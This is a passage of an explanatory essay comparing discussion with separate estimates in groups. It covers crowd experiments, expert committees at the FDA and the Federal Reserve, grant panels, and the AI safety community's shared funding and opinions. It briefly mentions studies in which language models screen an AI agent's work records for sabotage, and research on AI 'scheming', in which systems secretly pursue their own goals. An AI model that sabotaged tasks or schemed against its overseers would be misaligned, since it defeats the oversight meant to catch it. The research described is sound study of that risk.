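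Meetings have central members too, even when everyone is free to speak. On the dam panel, the chair's estimate of 3 percent influenced everyone, but the geologist's estimate of 30 percent influenced almost nobody. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) describes the outcome in highly centralized groups as the "wisdom of the few", because it depends only on how accurate the central members are. If the chair had held the photographs instead of the geologist, the panel's final estimate could have been well above the average of the sealed estimates.

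### Many small groups that talk

The strongest experimental result in favor of discussion comes from a 2015 TEDx event in Buenos Aires. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment, in which 5,180 audience members took part. They first wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, while a sixth person recorded the results. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

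Averaging all the first answers gave an error 52 percent smaller than that of individual answers, the usual benefit of a crowd. Averaging the agreed answers of only four groups gave an error 49 percent smaller than averaging the first answers of all 1,400 people in the 280 groups with complete records.

Discussion produced more accurate answers than averaging only when the researchers combined several groups. A single group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five first answers, and the combined answer of two groups was no more accurate than the average of ten. With three groups, the combined answer was more accurate than the average of 15 first answers. An authority with only one panel therefore can't count on this gain.

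The answers that groups agreed on after discussion were slightly less biased than the averages of the same groups' first answers, so discussion removed some of the shared error that averaging cannot remove. Discussion also made answers more alike within each group and more different between groups. A second answer from the same group then added little new information, but an answer from another group was likely to have a different error, so averaging across groups canceled more of the error.

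The average of five private answers that people gave afterward, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of all the first answers in the auditorium. For a given number of private answers, drawing each from a different group gave an error 26 percent smaller, on average, than drawing them in sets of five from the same groups. An authority with 35 experts could apply this by holding seven separate discussions and combining the answers.

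People didn't need to reach agreement to benefit from discussion. Overall, the average of the private answers after discussion was more accurate than the average of the agreed answers, although this varied with the question. A second try alone can't account for the improvement, since answers to the four questions nobody discussed improved by less than 3 percent.

Navajas and colleagues repeated the procedure in a laboratory with 100 students in 20 groups. The average of four groups' agreed answers was again more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers from the auditorium. When asked how they had reached agreement, the students gave an average rating of 7.7 out of 10 to "We shared arguments and reasoned together", and between 3.5 and 5 to averaging their estimates. People may flatter themselves in such reports, but the researchers also simulated seven simple rules that the auditorium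 groups might have used, including taking the median and following the most confident member. The groups' real answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules.

Both crowds answered trivia questions in groups where nobody had a career or budget at stake. The minute of discussion may have been too short for anyone to start acting as chair. An expert panel that works together for months could lack some of these advantages, though it would also have far more evidence to discuss.

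The experiments differ in several respects at once:

| Experiment | What people exchanged | Group | Change in the combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Numbers | 12 people with the same information | No significant improvement |
| Becker and colleagues, decentralized | Numbers | 40 people with equal connections | More accurate |
| Becker and colleagues, centralized | Numbers | 40 people, one with far more connections | Better or worse, depending on the central member |
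| Navajas and colleagues | Numbers and reasons | Many separate groups of five | Much more accurate with three or more groups |

Sharing reasons matters most when nearly everyone starts with the same mistake. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, studied 500 online groups of two to five people working on a logic puzzle. Participants see four cards showing a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the vowel and the even number. The right choice is the vowel and the odd number, because a vowel behind the odd number would break the rule.

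Combining separate answers tends to preserve a mistake like this one. Discussion raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.72, where 1 means all four cards right. In 44 percent of the groups in which at least one member ended with the correct solution, no member had started with it. Groups with more varied starting answers improved more, whether or not one of those answers was correct.

The puzzle suits discussion unusually well because anyone who sees the right answer can explain it to the others. Nobody can demonstrate in the same way that a dam has a 4 percent chance of failing. But such an estimate depends on smaller claims, such as what muddy seepage usually means, which experts can often settle by argument.

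### Forecasting teams and prediction markets

The Good Judgment Project provided a longer test with real events. This research team entered a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011. Volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, and the organizers later scored them against what happened. The usual measure was the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

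Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported the main comparison in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). They randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, to work alone but see others' forecasts, or to work in online teams. The teams were the most accurate. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that in the first year the teams were 23 percent more accurate than people working alone.

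Seeing other people's numbers was therefore not enough to match a team. Team members could also share news and question one another's reasoning, and they may have worked harder because teammates were watching. The project had also warned them about groupthink. They never had to agree, and each member submitted a separate forecast. The result supports discussion followed by separate judgments, but it doesn't support discussing until everyone agrees.

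Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared the project's methods with prediction markets in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, for 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the stated probabilities. But the teams beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then corrected the combined figure for typical over- or underconfidence. The teams' advantage was clearest in the early months of long-running questions.

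Much of that advantage depended on feedback. The researchers could weight people by past accuracy because earlier questions had been resolved.

A small trial seems at first to favor markets over meetings more directly. In *Conditional Prediction Markets as Corporate Decision Support Systems*, Sprenger, Bolster and Venkateswaran divided 96 students into 24 groups of four. Each group predicted the market shares of five new cell phones among students. Twelve groups met and agreed on a forecast, and the other twelve traded contracts whose value depended on each phone's market share.

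The markets' forecasts missed by 2.9 percentage points on average, about half the meetings' error, and varied less from group to group, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 7.9 for the meetings. After the researchers excluded one extreme case, a meeting group's error tended to rise with the error of the member the others named as most influential. The average accuracy of the group's members did not predict its result. This fits the research on centralized networks, since the students could correct one another but not the person they listened to most.

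The comparison has serious weaknesses, though. The price for every phone started at $20, equivalent to a forecast of 20 percent, and the phones' actual shares in the researchers' survey ran from 13 to 29 percent. Someone who left all five prices unchanged would have missed by only 4.9 points on average, so the starting price probably accounts for much of the traders' accuracy and consistency. The survey had only 134 respondents and was used in place of sales figures, which didn't yet exist. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias' *Talking Versus Trading* adds that a meeting had to beat 11 other groups to win a prize, while a trader had to beat only three people, which may have encouraged the meetings to gamble on extreme forecasts.

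The traders could also talk to one another, so their better results suggest at most that four people who can talk do better when each can also act on a private opinion. The results can't show that groups do better without discussion.

### Estimating, talking and estimating again

Several procedures put discussion between two rounds of private estimates. The oldest well-known one is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963. It works as follows:

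1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
2. A moderator sends the answers and reasons to everyone, without names.
3. Each expert considers them and answers again.
4. The moderator repeats the exchange, traditionally until the experts agree, and reports the mean or median.

On the dam panel, all seven members would read that someone had put the risk at 30 percent because of muddy water at the foot of the dam. They wouldn't know who made the estimate, so they couldn't dismiss it for coming from the newest member. But they also wouldn't know that this member was a geologist, which might have made them take it more seriously.

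In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) cite a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright. The review found that Delphi groups did better than separate estimates in most of the studies that compared them, and usually did better than ordinary meetings. Rowe, Wright and McColl later found that feedback helped whether it consisted of statistics or arguments. These findings made the Zurich result surprising, and Gürçay and colleagues tested whether people needed to exchange reasons as well as numbers.

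Students at the University of Pennsylvania answered 16 questions, such as how tall the world's tallest building is. Some students answered twice without any contact. Others answered, spent 90 seconds in an online chat with a group of 8 to 10, and answered again privately. The chat page showed everyone's first estimate and confidence. Each condition had 92 to 96 students.

Students who chatted improved significantly on 12 of the 16 questions, whether the researchers paid them for their own accuracy or the group's, while students who had no contact didn't improve significantly on any. On the circumference of the Earth, which is 24,901 miles, the median error of students paid for their own accuracy fell from 20,500 miles to 7,099. But some misconceptions persisted, such as the share of Americans with a pet, where the median error was 23 points before the chat and 25 afterward.

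These are individuals' errors, and individuals improved in Zurich too. Someone with a wild guess usually gains by moving toward the group's middle, even if the middle doesn't change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a member's second estimate is more accurate than the first, but weaker evidence that the average of the second estimates is more accurate. The Buenos Aires experiment fills part of this gap, because it measured the average and found that it improved.

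The IDEA protocol, which researchers in Australia developed from the Delphi method, allows open discussion and drops the requirement to agree. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Experts investigate the question separately. For a quantity, each gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between the two limits.
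2. They see one another's estimates without names and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks for evidence and checks that everyone has understood the question in the same way.
3. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 participants in eight groups, who predicted 14 measurements of conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were nearly always more accurate than the individuals' estimates, and discussion improved both. Some of the benefit of discussion came from clearing up ambiguous wording. Averaging sealed estimates can't do this, because two experts who understand a question differently are estimating different things. A 2022 tournament on existential risks used a similar sequence of private estimates and discussion.

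Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked in Delft, developed a method that needs neither agreement nor a second estimate. It is often called the classical model. The experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the organizer knows or will soon know. For each quantity, they give three values, which they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. The organizer then scores each expert on calibration and informativeness. A well-calibrated expert's ranges, from the lowest value to the highest, contain the true value about 90 percent of the time, and an informative expert's ranges are narrow. The two scores are multiplied to give each expert a weight on the real questions, and experts with very poor calibration may get no weight.

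Suppose the geologist does so well on seed questions about other dams that she receives half the total weight, and the other six share the rest equally. The panel's estimate becomes 17 percent instead of the 8 percent that a plain average gives. But her weight reflects her skill on the seed questions, not the photographs. If a hydrologist had scored best, Cooke's method would have given the photographs less influence than a plain average does.

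Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 professional applications of the method. When they used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which is a generous test, weighting by performance beat equal weighting in all but one application. When they judged the results on seed questions they had held back, the performance-weighted answers were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, though about twice as informative. An organizer also has to find seed questions that resemble the real one, which is easy enough for flood levels but very hard for an event that has never happened.

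### Groups of language models

Researchers can copy a language model, which they can't do with a human expert, to find out how much a discussion depends on differences among its members. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, September 2026) adapted the Buenos Aires procedure for groups of three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models first answered separately, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds with instructions to try to reach consensus. In three of the four studies, they then answered separately again.

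The tasks were counting plastic disks in photographs of a jar, judging 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, spotting sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecasting the 2026 World Cup. In all four, a mixed group's agreed answer was more accurate on average than the mean of its three first answers. On the disk task, its squared error (on a logarithmic scale) was 16 percent lower. A single human group in Buenos Aires had no such advantage over the mean of five first answers.

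The disk task also directly tested whether reasons matter. Some models revised their answers after seeing the other two models' numbers, without any discussion. Their answers improved, but the groups that discussed the picture did better still.

On the sabotage task, the models had little trouble with the 25 harmless records, so there was almost nothing for discussion to improve. The combined group verdicts were more accurate than the combined separate ratings on 19 of the 25 records that contained sabotage. In the World Cup forecasts, the groups did better than separate forecasts on 31 of 44 events, and the researchers could not distinguish the groups' accuracy from that of a real-money prediction market.

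These gains disappeared when the researchers built groups from three copies of the same model, which they did for the disks and the conference papers. Averaging still had some value because the copies could produce different answers, but discussion added nothing further. The copies had learned from the same data, so they were likely to make the same errors.

However, the mixed groups were less accurate than Google's model alone on the disks and the World Cup, and less accurate than Anthropic's alone on the conference papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that nobody could have known in advance which model would be best, since the ranking changed with the task. Cooke's method could partly solve this problem. Testing the models on a few jars with known numbers of disks would probably have identified the best counter, though it is harder to think of a quick test for World Cup forecasts.

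*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) gives a less favorable picture of agreement. It tested debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of an AI model argued for opposite answers to a question about science or technology, and a judge decided which was right. The judges were 507 people and several AI models, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

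Human judges who read a debate alone improved from 41 to 58 percent correct. Others read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent after the reading and was 62 percent after the discussion, so the discussion did not improve it. The researchers also calculated how accurate the groups would have been if they had voted after reading. Majority votes would have been right 62.5 percent of the time, and votes weighted by confidence 65 percent. Voting improved more from its starting point, but its final accuracy was almost the same as that of discussion.

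When three copies of the same AI model, acting as judges, had to reach consensus after reading a debate, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. The loss came from panels in which most judges had started with the correct belief. Accuracy on those panels fell from 93 to 82 percent. A judge in the minority after the debate changed its answer 54 percent of the time when the panel had to agree, and 25 percent of the time when it didn't. Asch's students faced similar pressure, but unlike the AI judges, they also risked embarrassment in front of classmates.

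Whether correct or mistaken minorities gave way more often depended on the makeup of the panel. In three-judge panels made up of copies of one model and not required to agree, outnumbered judges who were right abandoned the correct answer 26 percent of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it only 18 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, these rates were almost exactly reversed. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 percent but lowered that of seven-copy panels from 51 to 48 percent.

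Carro and colleagues gave the judges in the mixed panels different personal backgrounds as well as different underlying models, so either could have caused the improvement. They didn't test voting in mixed panels, where discussion worked best, so they couldn't compare the two methods there. They also tested forced consensus only in panels of copies of the same model. The mixed groups in the September study were told to seek consensus and still improved, which suggests that demanding agreement does the most harm when members have little to teach one another.

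## Evidence from expert committees at work

Most people in these experiments had little at stake, and few were experts on what they judged. Members of a drug committee or a central bank know their subject and have careers and colleagues to consider. Researchers can seldom assign such people to different procedures at random. Some of the best evidence therefore comes from institutions that changed their rules for everyone at once, although other things usually changed at about the same time.

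### Voting in turn on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts about difficult applications for new drugs and medical devices. A committee typically meets for a day to hear from the manufacturer and the agency, discuss the evidence, and vote on questions such as whether the drug is safe. Until 2007, members voted aloud, one after another, explaining their votes as they went. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, quote a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx at which the first member to vote said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

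Since August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees have voted at the same moment, usually by pressing buttons. They say how they voted and why only after the tally. The agency wanted to stop later voters from copying earlier ones, as people do in an information cascade. It decided against secret ballots because it wanted the public to know which expert held which opinion. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) lists the suspicion that experts collude with drug companies among the reasons for keeping the votes public.

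Newham and Midjord compared 10,466 votes on 813 questions from before and after committees switched from sequential to simultaneous voting. Committees were unanimous on 48 percent of questions under the old rule and 29 percent under the new one. That difference alone doesn't prove that members copied one another, since the later drugs may have been more contentious. So the researchers built a statistical model in which some members rely only on their own assessment and others also consider the votes already cast. They used the simultaneous votes to help estimate how often members would have agreed without seeing each other's votes, and the order of votes in the earlier meetings to help estimate how many members were open to influence.

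By this estimate, about half the members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9 percent of the votes cast in turn were "herd votes", which the member would have cast the other way without seeing the others. Otherwise, members who considered earlier votes already agreed with them or had strong enough evidence of their own not to be swayed. The average question drew about 13 votes, so there was roughly one herd vote per question, enough to turn a 12 to 1 result into a unanimous one. The agency followed 97 percent of unanimous recommendations and 82 percent of majority ones, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, although the unanimous cases were probably clearer too.

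Temporary members were more open to influence than regular members (55 versus 38 percent). They may have been more timid, but they also had more reason to defer, since regular members were better informed according to the model.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers 1997 to 2005 meetings of a panel on heart and circulatory devices that ended in split votes. Members who spoke later were more often in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously. If members were copying earlier speakers, those who spoke later should have been in the minority less often. However, the paper leaves out unanimous votes, where copying would have been most complete, so the result doesn't rule copying out.

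### How the voting rule changed the discussion

Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, argue that people have underestimated the effects of oral voting and of abolishing it. The voting method may affect how members behave hours before the vote. A member who expects to hear ten colleagues vote and give their reasons can learn from them without asking questions. If everyone votes at once, the member has to learn from them beforehand.

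*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* tests this idea on transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. After the change, members directed more of their questions to one another by name (9.9 percent of all questions, up from 8.0) and shared speaking time more equally. The researchers also measured the breadth of each discussion, using software that maps words by meaning to see how widely a meeting's words were scattered. Discussions were broader after 2007, and committees with broader discussions were less often unanimous. The researchers attribute just over half of the fall in unanimity to the broader discussion.

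If they are right, keeping judgments separate at the end of the meeting improved the deliberation that came before. But the measure is abstract. The scatter grew by an average of about 3 percent along each of the map's 100 dimensions, which doesn't show whether the extra subjects were relevant to the drug. A harder application could also produce both a wider discussion and a split vote. Newham and Midjord's model assumes that the voting rule doesn't change the discussion, so it may count some agreement that came from narrower discussions as copying.

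The researchers then looked at what happened to drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. A boxed warning is the agency's strongest safety warning.

| Later event | Drugs evaluated before the change | Drugs evaluated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn because of safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Approved without a boxed warning but given one later | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
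| Approved with a boxed warning that the FDA later strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 67 percent of drugs before the change and 72 percent after it, so they hadn't simply become stricter. When the researchers adjusted for the shorter time newer drugs had been on the market, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant.

That fall may have another explanation. In the same data, 39 percent of the earlier drugs already had a boxed warning at approval, compared with 53 percent of the later ones, and the FDA rather than the committee has the final say on labels. Congress also gave the agency new powers over drug safety in September 2007, a month after the voting change. Every committee switched at the same time, so none kept the old rule for comparison. The findings on unanimity and discussion held up when the researchers looked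 only at the three years on either side of the change, which helps to rule out slow trends but not the effects of the new law.

### Speaking on the record at the Federal Reserve

Drug committees had long voted in public, but members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, thought until 1993 that no verbatim record of their discussions survived. The Federal Reserve taped the meetings to help staff write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. That October, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts. Greenspan had warned that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect it to publish future ones too.

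Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used this episode to separate two effects of accountability. People who know others will read their words have a reason to prepare better, but also a reason not to stand out. The structure of the meetings helped separate the two. Members first described the state of the economy, largely from prepared material. Greenspan then proposed a policy, and the others responded.

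After the revelation, members made about 16 percent fewer statements in the policy discussion and used more numbers. Because the economy was also changing, the researchers compared newer and more experienced members at the same meetings, reasoning that people with short records have more to prove. Newcomers increased their use of numbers in the first part of the meeting by more than members with 20 more years in the Fed did, and the difference was about half the previous average for all members. Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics there. In the policy discussion, they asked fewer questions, kept to fewer topics and spoke less like people who were about to disagree with Greenspan.

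This looks like better preparation in the first part and greater conformity in the second, but both findings have weaknesses. When the researchers pretended that the change had happened in October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers rose by a similar amount, although that rise wasn't statistically significant. The researchers predicted disagreement from the topics a person discussed. When they used a record of actual disagreements, which the economist Ellen Meade had compiled from the transcripts, they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans.

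To find out which effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues measured how well the topics one member discussed predicted what the others, and Greenspan in particular, discussed later. Newcomers scored higher after 1993, so they concluded that better preparation outweighed conformity. But conformity could also raise the score, because a newcomer who sticks to whatever everyone is already discussing will seem to predict what colleagues discuss next. The study also doesn't test whether interest-rate decisions improved.

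Calomiris (2020) argues that members of the Federal Open Market Committee negotiate away potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. The Fed's governors cast 204 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993 (between five and six a year), but only four from 1994 to 2013. Dissents by the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks fell much less, from 169 (about 4.6 a year) to 72 (3.6 a year). Both groups knew that the Fed would publish what they said, so publication alone can't easily explain why the governors almost stopped dissenting. The governors, who all work in Washington, also had more private contact with the chairman. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan visited each of them before meetings to explain which policy he was leaning toward.

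Such conversations probably don't explain the changes that Hansen and colleagues found, since their main results became stronger when they excluded every governor except Greenspan. But a public record can omit disagreements that members settled elsewhere.

The drug committees and the Fed both record members' opinions by name, but at different stages of deliberation. Since 2007, drug committee members have had to vote before learning where the majority stands, and then defend their votes in public. Newcomers at the Fed had to speak on the record after Greenspan had announced a preference. Accountability probably encourages more conformity when members speak after the chair, because they already know the safest opinion. The Fed could have kept the published transcripts and still asked members to write down their preferred policy before Greenspan spoke.

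### Grant panels that agree with themselves

Funding agencies often have a few scientists score each research proposal separately before a larger panel meets to discuss it. Reviewers usually agree more after the discussion. This agreement makes the scores more reliable only if a different panel would have given similar scores.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, tested this with 42 scientists who had won grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They divided the scientists into four panels, which reviewed overlapping sets of 25 real applications for cancer research. Three members of a panel scored each application in advance, from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the half with the best scores, and the three reviewers scored those again.

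On average, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores shrank from about 1.9 points to 0.9. But for the 12 applications that more than one panel discussed, the gap between the panels' average scores grew from 0.7 points to 1.3. With so few applications, this increase was only borderline statistically significant.

Two panels began with the same average score for one application, 3.0, but ended with different scores. In one panel, all three reviewers announced a 4 after the discussion. The chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that "four is a very high score". One reviewer changed to a 5, and the other two immediately did the same. In the other panel, the reviewers' average stayed at 3.0.

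The rest of the panel scores privately, but under NIH rules they are expected to stay within the range the three reviewers have announced or tell the panel that they are going outside it. If all three reviewers say 5, anyone who wants to give a 3 has to disagree openly. Collecting everyone's scores before the reviewers announce theirs would remove this pressure to conform.

Wider gaps between panels don't prove that discussion made the scores worse. In the Buenos Aires experiment, discussion also made groups differ more from one another, yet the average of several groups became more accurate. But an NIH application normally goes to one panel, so the differences between panels don't average out. And no one can check an application's score against a known correct answer, as Navajas and colleagues could with estimates of the Eiffel Tower's height.

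Other evidence suggests that discussion increases agreement within a panel more than it increases reliability. Pier and colleagues describe a Finnish trial in which researchers randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that scored the same 65 applications. Discussion didn't make the scores more reliable. In actual NIH reviews, *NIH peer review* found considerably less variation among reviewers after discussion, but those data can't show what another panel would have decided. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion changes whether a proposal is funded in only 10 to 13 percent of cases.

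Panels don't always disagree so much. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers in the European Union's Marie Curie program agreed closely even in their separate assessments, so the consensus meetings had little disagreement to resolve. Australia's main medical research funder gave 60 applications from early-career researchers to two panels, without telling them which ones were duplicates. The panels reached the same decision on 83 percent of them. Even so, about two in five of the applications that at least one panel chose to fund were rejected by the other.

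### Shared sources on Iraqi weapons

A second panel is much less useful when it relies on the same poor evidence as the first. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons program.

According to Sunstein, the Senate committee that found groupthink at the CIA also described selective information gathering, pressure to conform or withhold criticism, and a tendency to reject information that contradicted the presumption about Iraq. The committee could compare the analysts' conduct with the agencies' own procedures, but not with a second group of analysts who had assessed the same evidence separately, so it couldn't show that such a group would have done better.

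The rival explanation is that the evidence was bad. UN weapons inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, and little reliable information came out afterward. Claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories depended heavily on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted to lying. Even analysts who never spoke to one another would have read reports based on his story. The political scientist Robert Jervis objected that Janis's theory concerns small, close-knit groups, whereas these judgments came from many analysts in several large agencies. Jervis thought their main conclusions were wrong but fairly reasonable given the evidence they had.

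The 2002 estimate fits neither explanation perfectly. No agency dissented from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so averaging wouldn't have helped. On the nuclear program, though, the estimate recorded a dissent by the State Department's intelligence office. Specialists at the Energy Department also doubted that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They knew more about centrifuges than most of the analysts who disagreed with them. On that question, giving more weight to the relevant experts would have worked better than either a plain average or a majority vote.

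Pressure to agree may have hidden other doubts. To find out how many, the Senate committee would have needed the probabilities analysts privately assigned before they learned their agencies' positions.

### The upper end of sea-level rise

Consensus can also leave out an outcome that experts consider possible but can't agree how to estimate. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports summarize climate research for governments, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. That range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the panel didn't think existing models could estimate it. The report stated the exclusion, but someone who saw only the range could have mistaken 59 centimeters for the worst case. In *Science* that year, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that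 the emphasis on consensus had drawn attention away from less likely but more dangerous outcomes.

In a 2019 paper, Jonathan Bamber, Oppenheimer, Cooke and two colleagues used Cooke's method to combine the probability ranges that 22 ice-sheet experts had each given. The combined estimate gave a 5 percent chance that the sea would rise by more than 238 centimeters by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C. The IPCC's 2013 report had given a range of 52 to 98 centimeters for its highest emissions scenario.

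Comparing 238 with 98 exaggerates the difference. The IPCC meant its range to have at least a two-in-three chance of containing the true figure, so values above 98 centimeters were possible. The corresponding range from the experts was 79 to 174 centimeters. Its upper end is still much higher than the IPCC's, but the two studies assumed somewhat different amounts of warming, and the experts had six more years of research to draw on. The experts also relied on much of the same research. A prominent 2016 study had suggested that tall Antarctic ice cliffs could collapse quickly, and later work has questioned it. If that study misled many of the experts, their combined estimate was probably too high.

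A consensus report can include extreme possibilities if its authors agree to describe them. In 2021 the IPCC, drawing partly on expert elicitation, wrote that it could not rule out a sea level rise approaching two meters by 2100 under very high emissions. Separate estimates can also lose this information. Bamber and colleagues could report a 5 percent chance of an extreme rise because they had asked each expert for a range and combined the ranges. If they had averaged only best guesses, a planner would have learned nothing about the worst cases.

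## The AI safety community: deference, insularity and shared opinions

Like the ice-sheet experts, members of the AI safety community (the researchers, grantmakers and writers who study the dangers of advanced AI) rely on much of the same research as one another. Many also share funders, live in the same few cities and entered the field after reading the same arguments. If most of them tell a government that human-level AI is close, the government needs some idea of how many independent judgments it is hearing.

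### Shared money, buildings and books

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, it gave $400 million in 2025, while Longview Philanthropy gave $60 million and Macroscopic $30 million. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* estimates that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder in the field. The imbalance may be shrinking, since the bulletin forecasts that in 2026 Coefficient Giving will give $1 billion, Longview $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, $250 million.

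A funder can make a field's opinions more alike without pressuring anyone, by supporting people whose plans it finds convincing. Those people can afford to stay in the field, and some of the others leave. A grant is not evidence that its recipient changed an opinion to get it.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, documents many of the community's other ties. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Funders and researchers live and work in "the same handful of buildings", mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and many are close friends or couples. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI companies' models, has a founder and several researchers who came from such companies. It has also hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview and the career-advice group 80,000 Hours. Alex Altair, an independent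 researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew.

New researchers often enter the field through the same training programs. One of these, MATS, pairs them with mentors and received about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier. It depends on the same small circle of donors as another program, ARENA. Many prominent researchers say that Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, or his long Harry Potter fan fiction, helped draw them into the field. Some researchers publish mainly on LessWrong, a web forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Writers have to earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, even if they work on the subject professionally. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided ordinary academic venues,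 one common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

These ties can narrow what people work on as well as what they believe. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, is the attempt to explain an AI model's behavior by examining its inner workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If Hendrycks is right, the field has the problem Solomon described, in which influences other than evidence all favor one line of research. But the concentration isn't permanent. The week Transformer published its article, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of this work.

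Transformer also quotes researchers who reviewed studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. They warned of "researcher bias and 'groupthink'", because a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers and had already argued that very powerful AI was near. Much of what they describe is a shared bias rather than groupthink in Janis's sense, since a worried researcher working alone, with no colleagues to please, could also read too much into an AI model's odd behavior.

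Selection would give members of the AI safety community similar opinions even if they never met. Suppose 1,000 people read an argument that AI could cause human extinction, 50 find it convincing, and those 50 take jobs in AI safety. A survey of the field would then find that everyone accepts the argument, although 95 percent of the people who read it did not. Agreement among the field's researchers after ten years of work would be better evidence for the argument, but those who changed their minds might have left by then.

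### What members say about the community

In 2024, the AI safety research nonprofit FAR AI published *Big Picture AI Safety*, the results of 17 interviews with specialists in the field. The interviewer spoke to them between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI could cause a catastrophe, how the AI safety community could prevent one, and what mistakes the community had made. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own understanding and to avoid deferring to others.

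Eight of the 17 thought the community was too insular, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted better relations with researchers who study AI's present harms, such as racial bias, or more contact with universities. Others complained about jargon or a lack of interest in the social sciences. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, thought some groups were so secretive about their results that they missed useful criticism.

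Four of the 17 interviewees thought too many members adopted the views of a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom. Of the interviewees' complaints, this one bears most directly on independence. One interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring".

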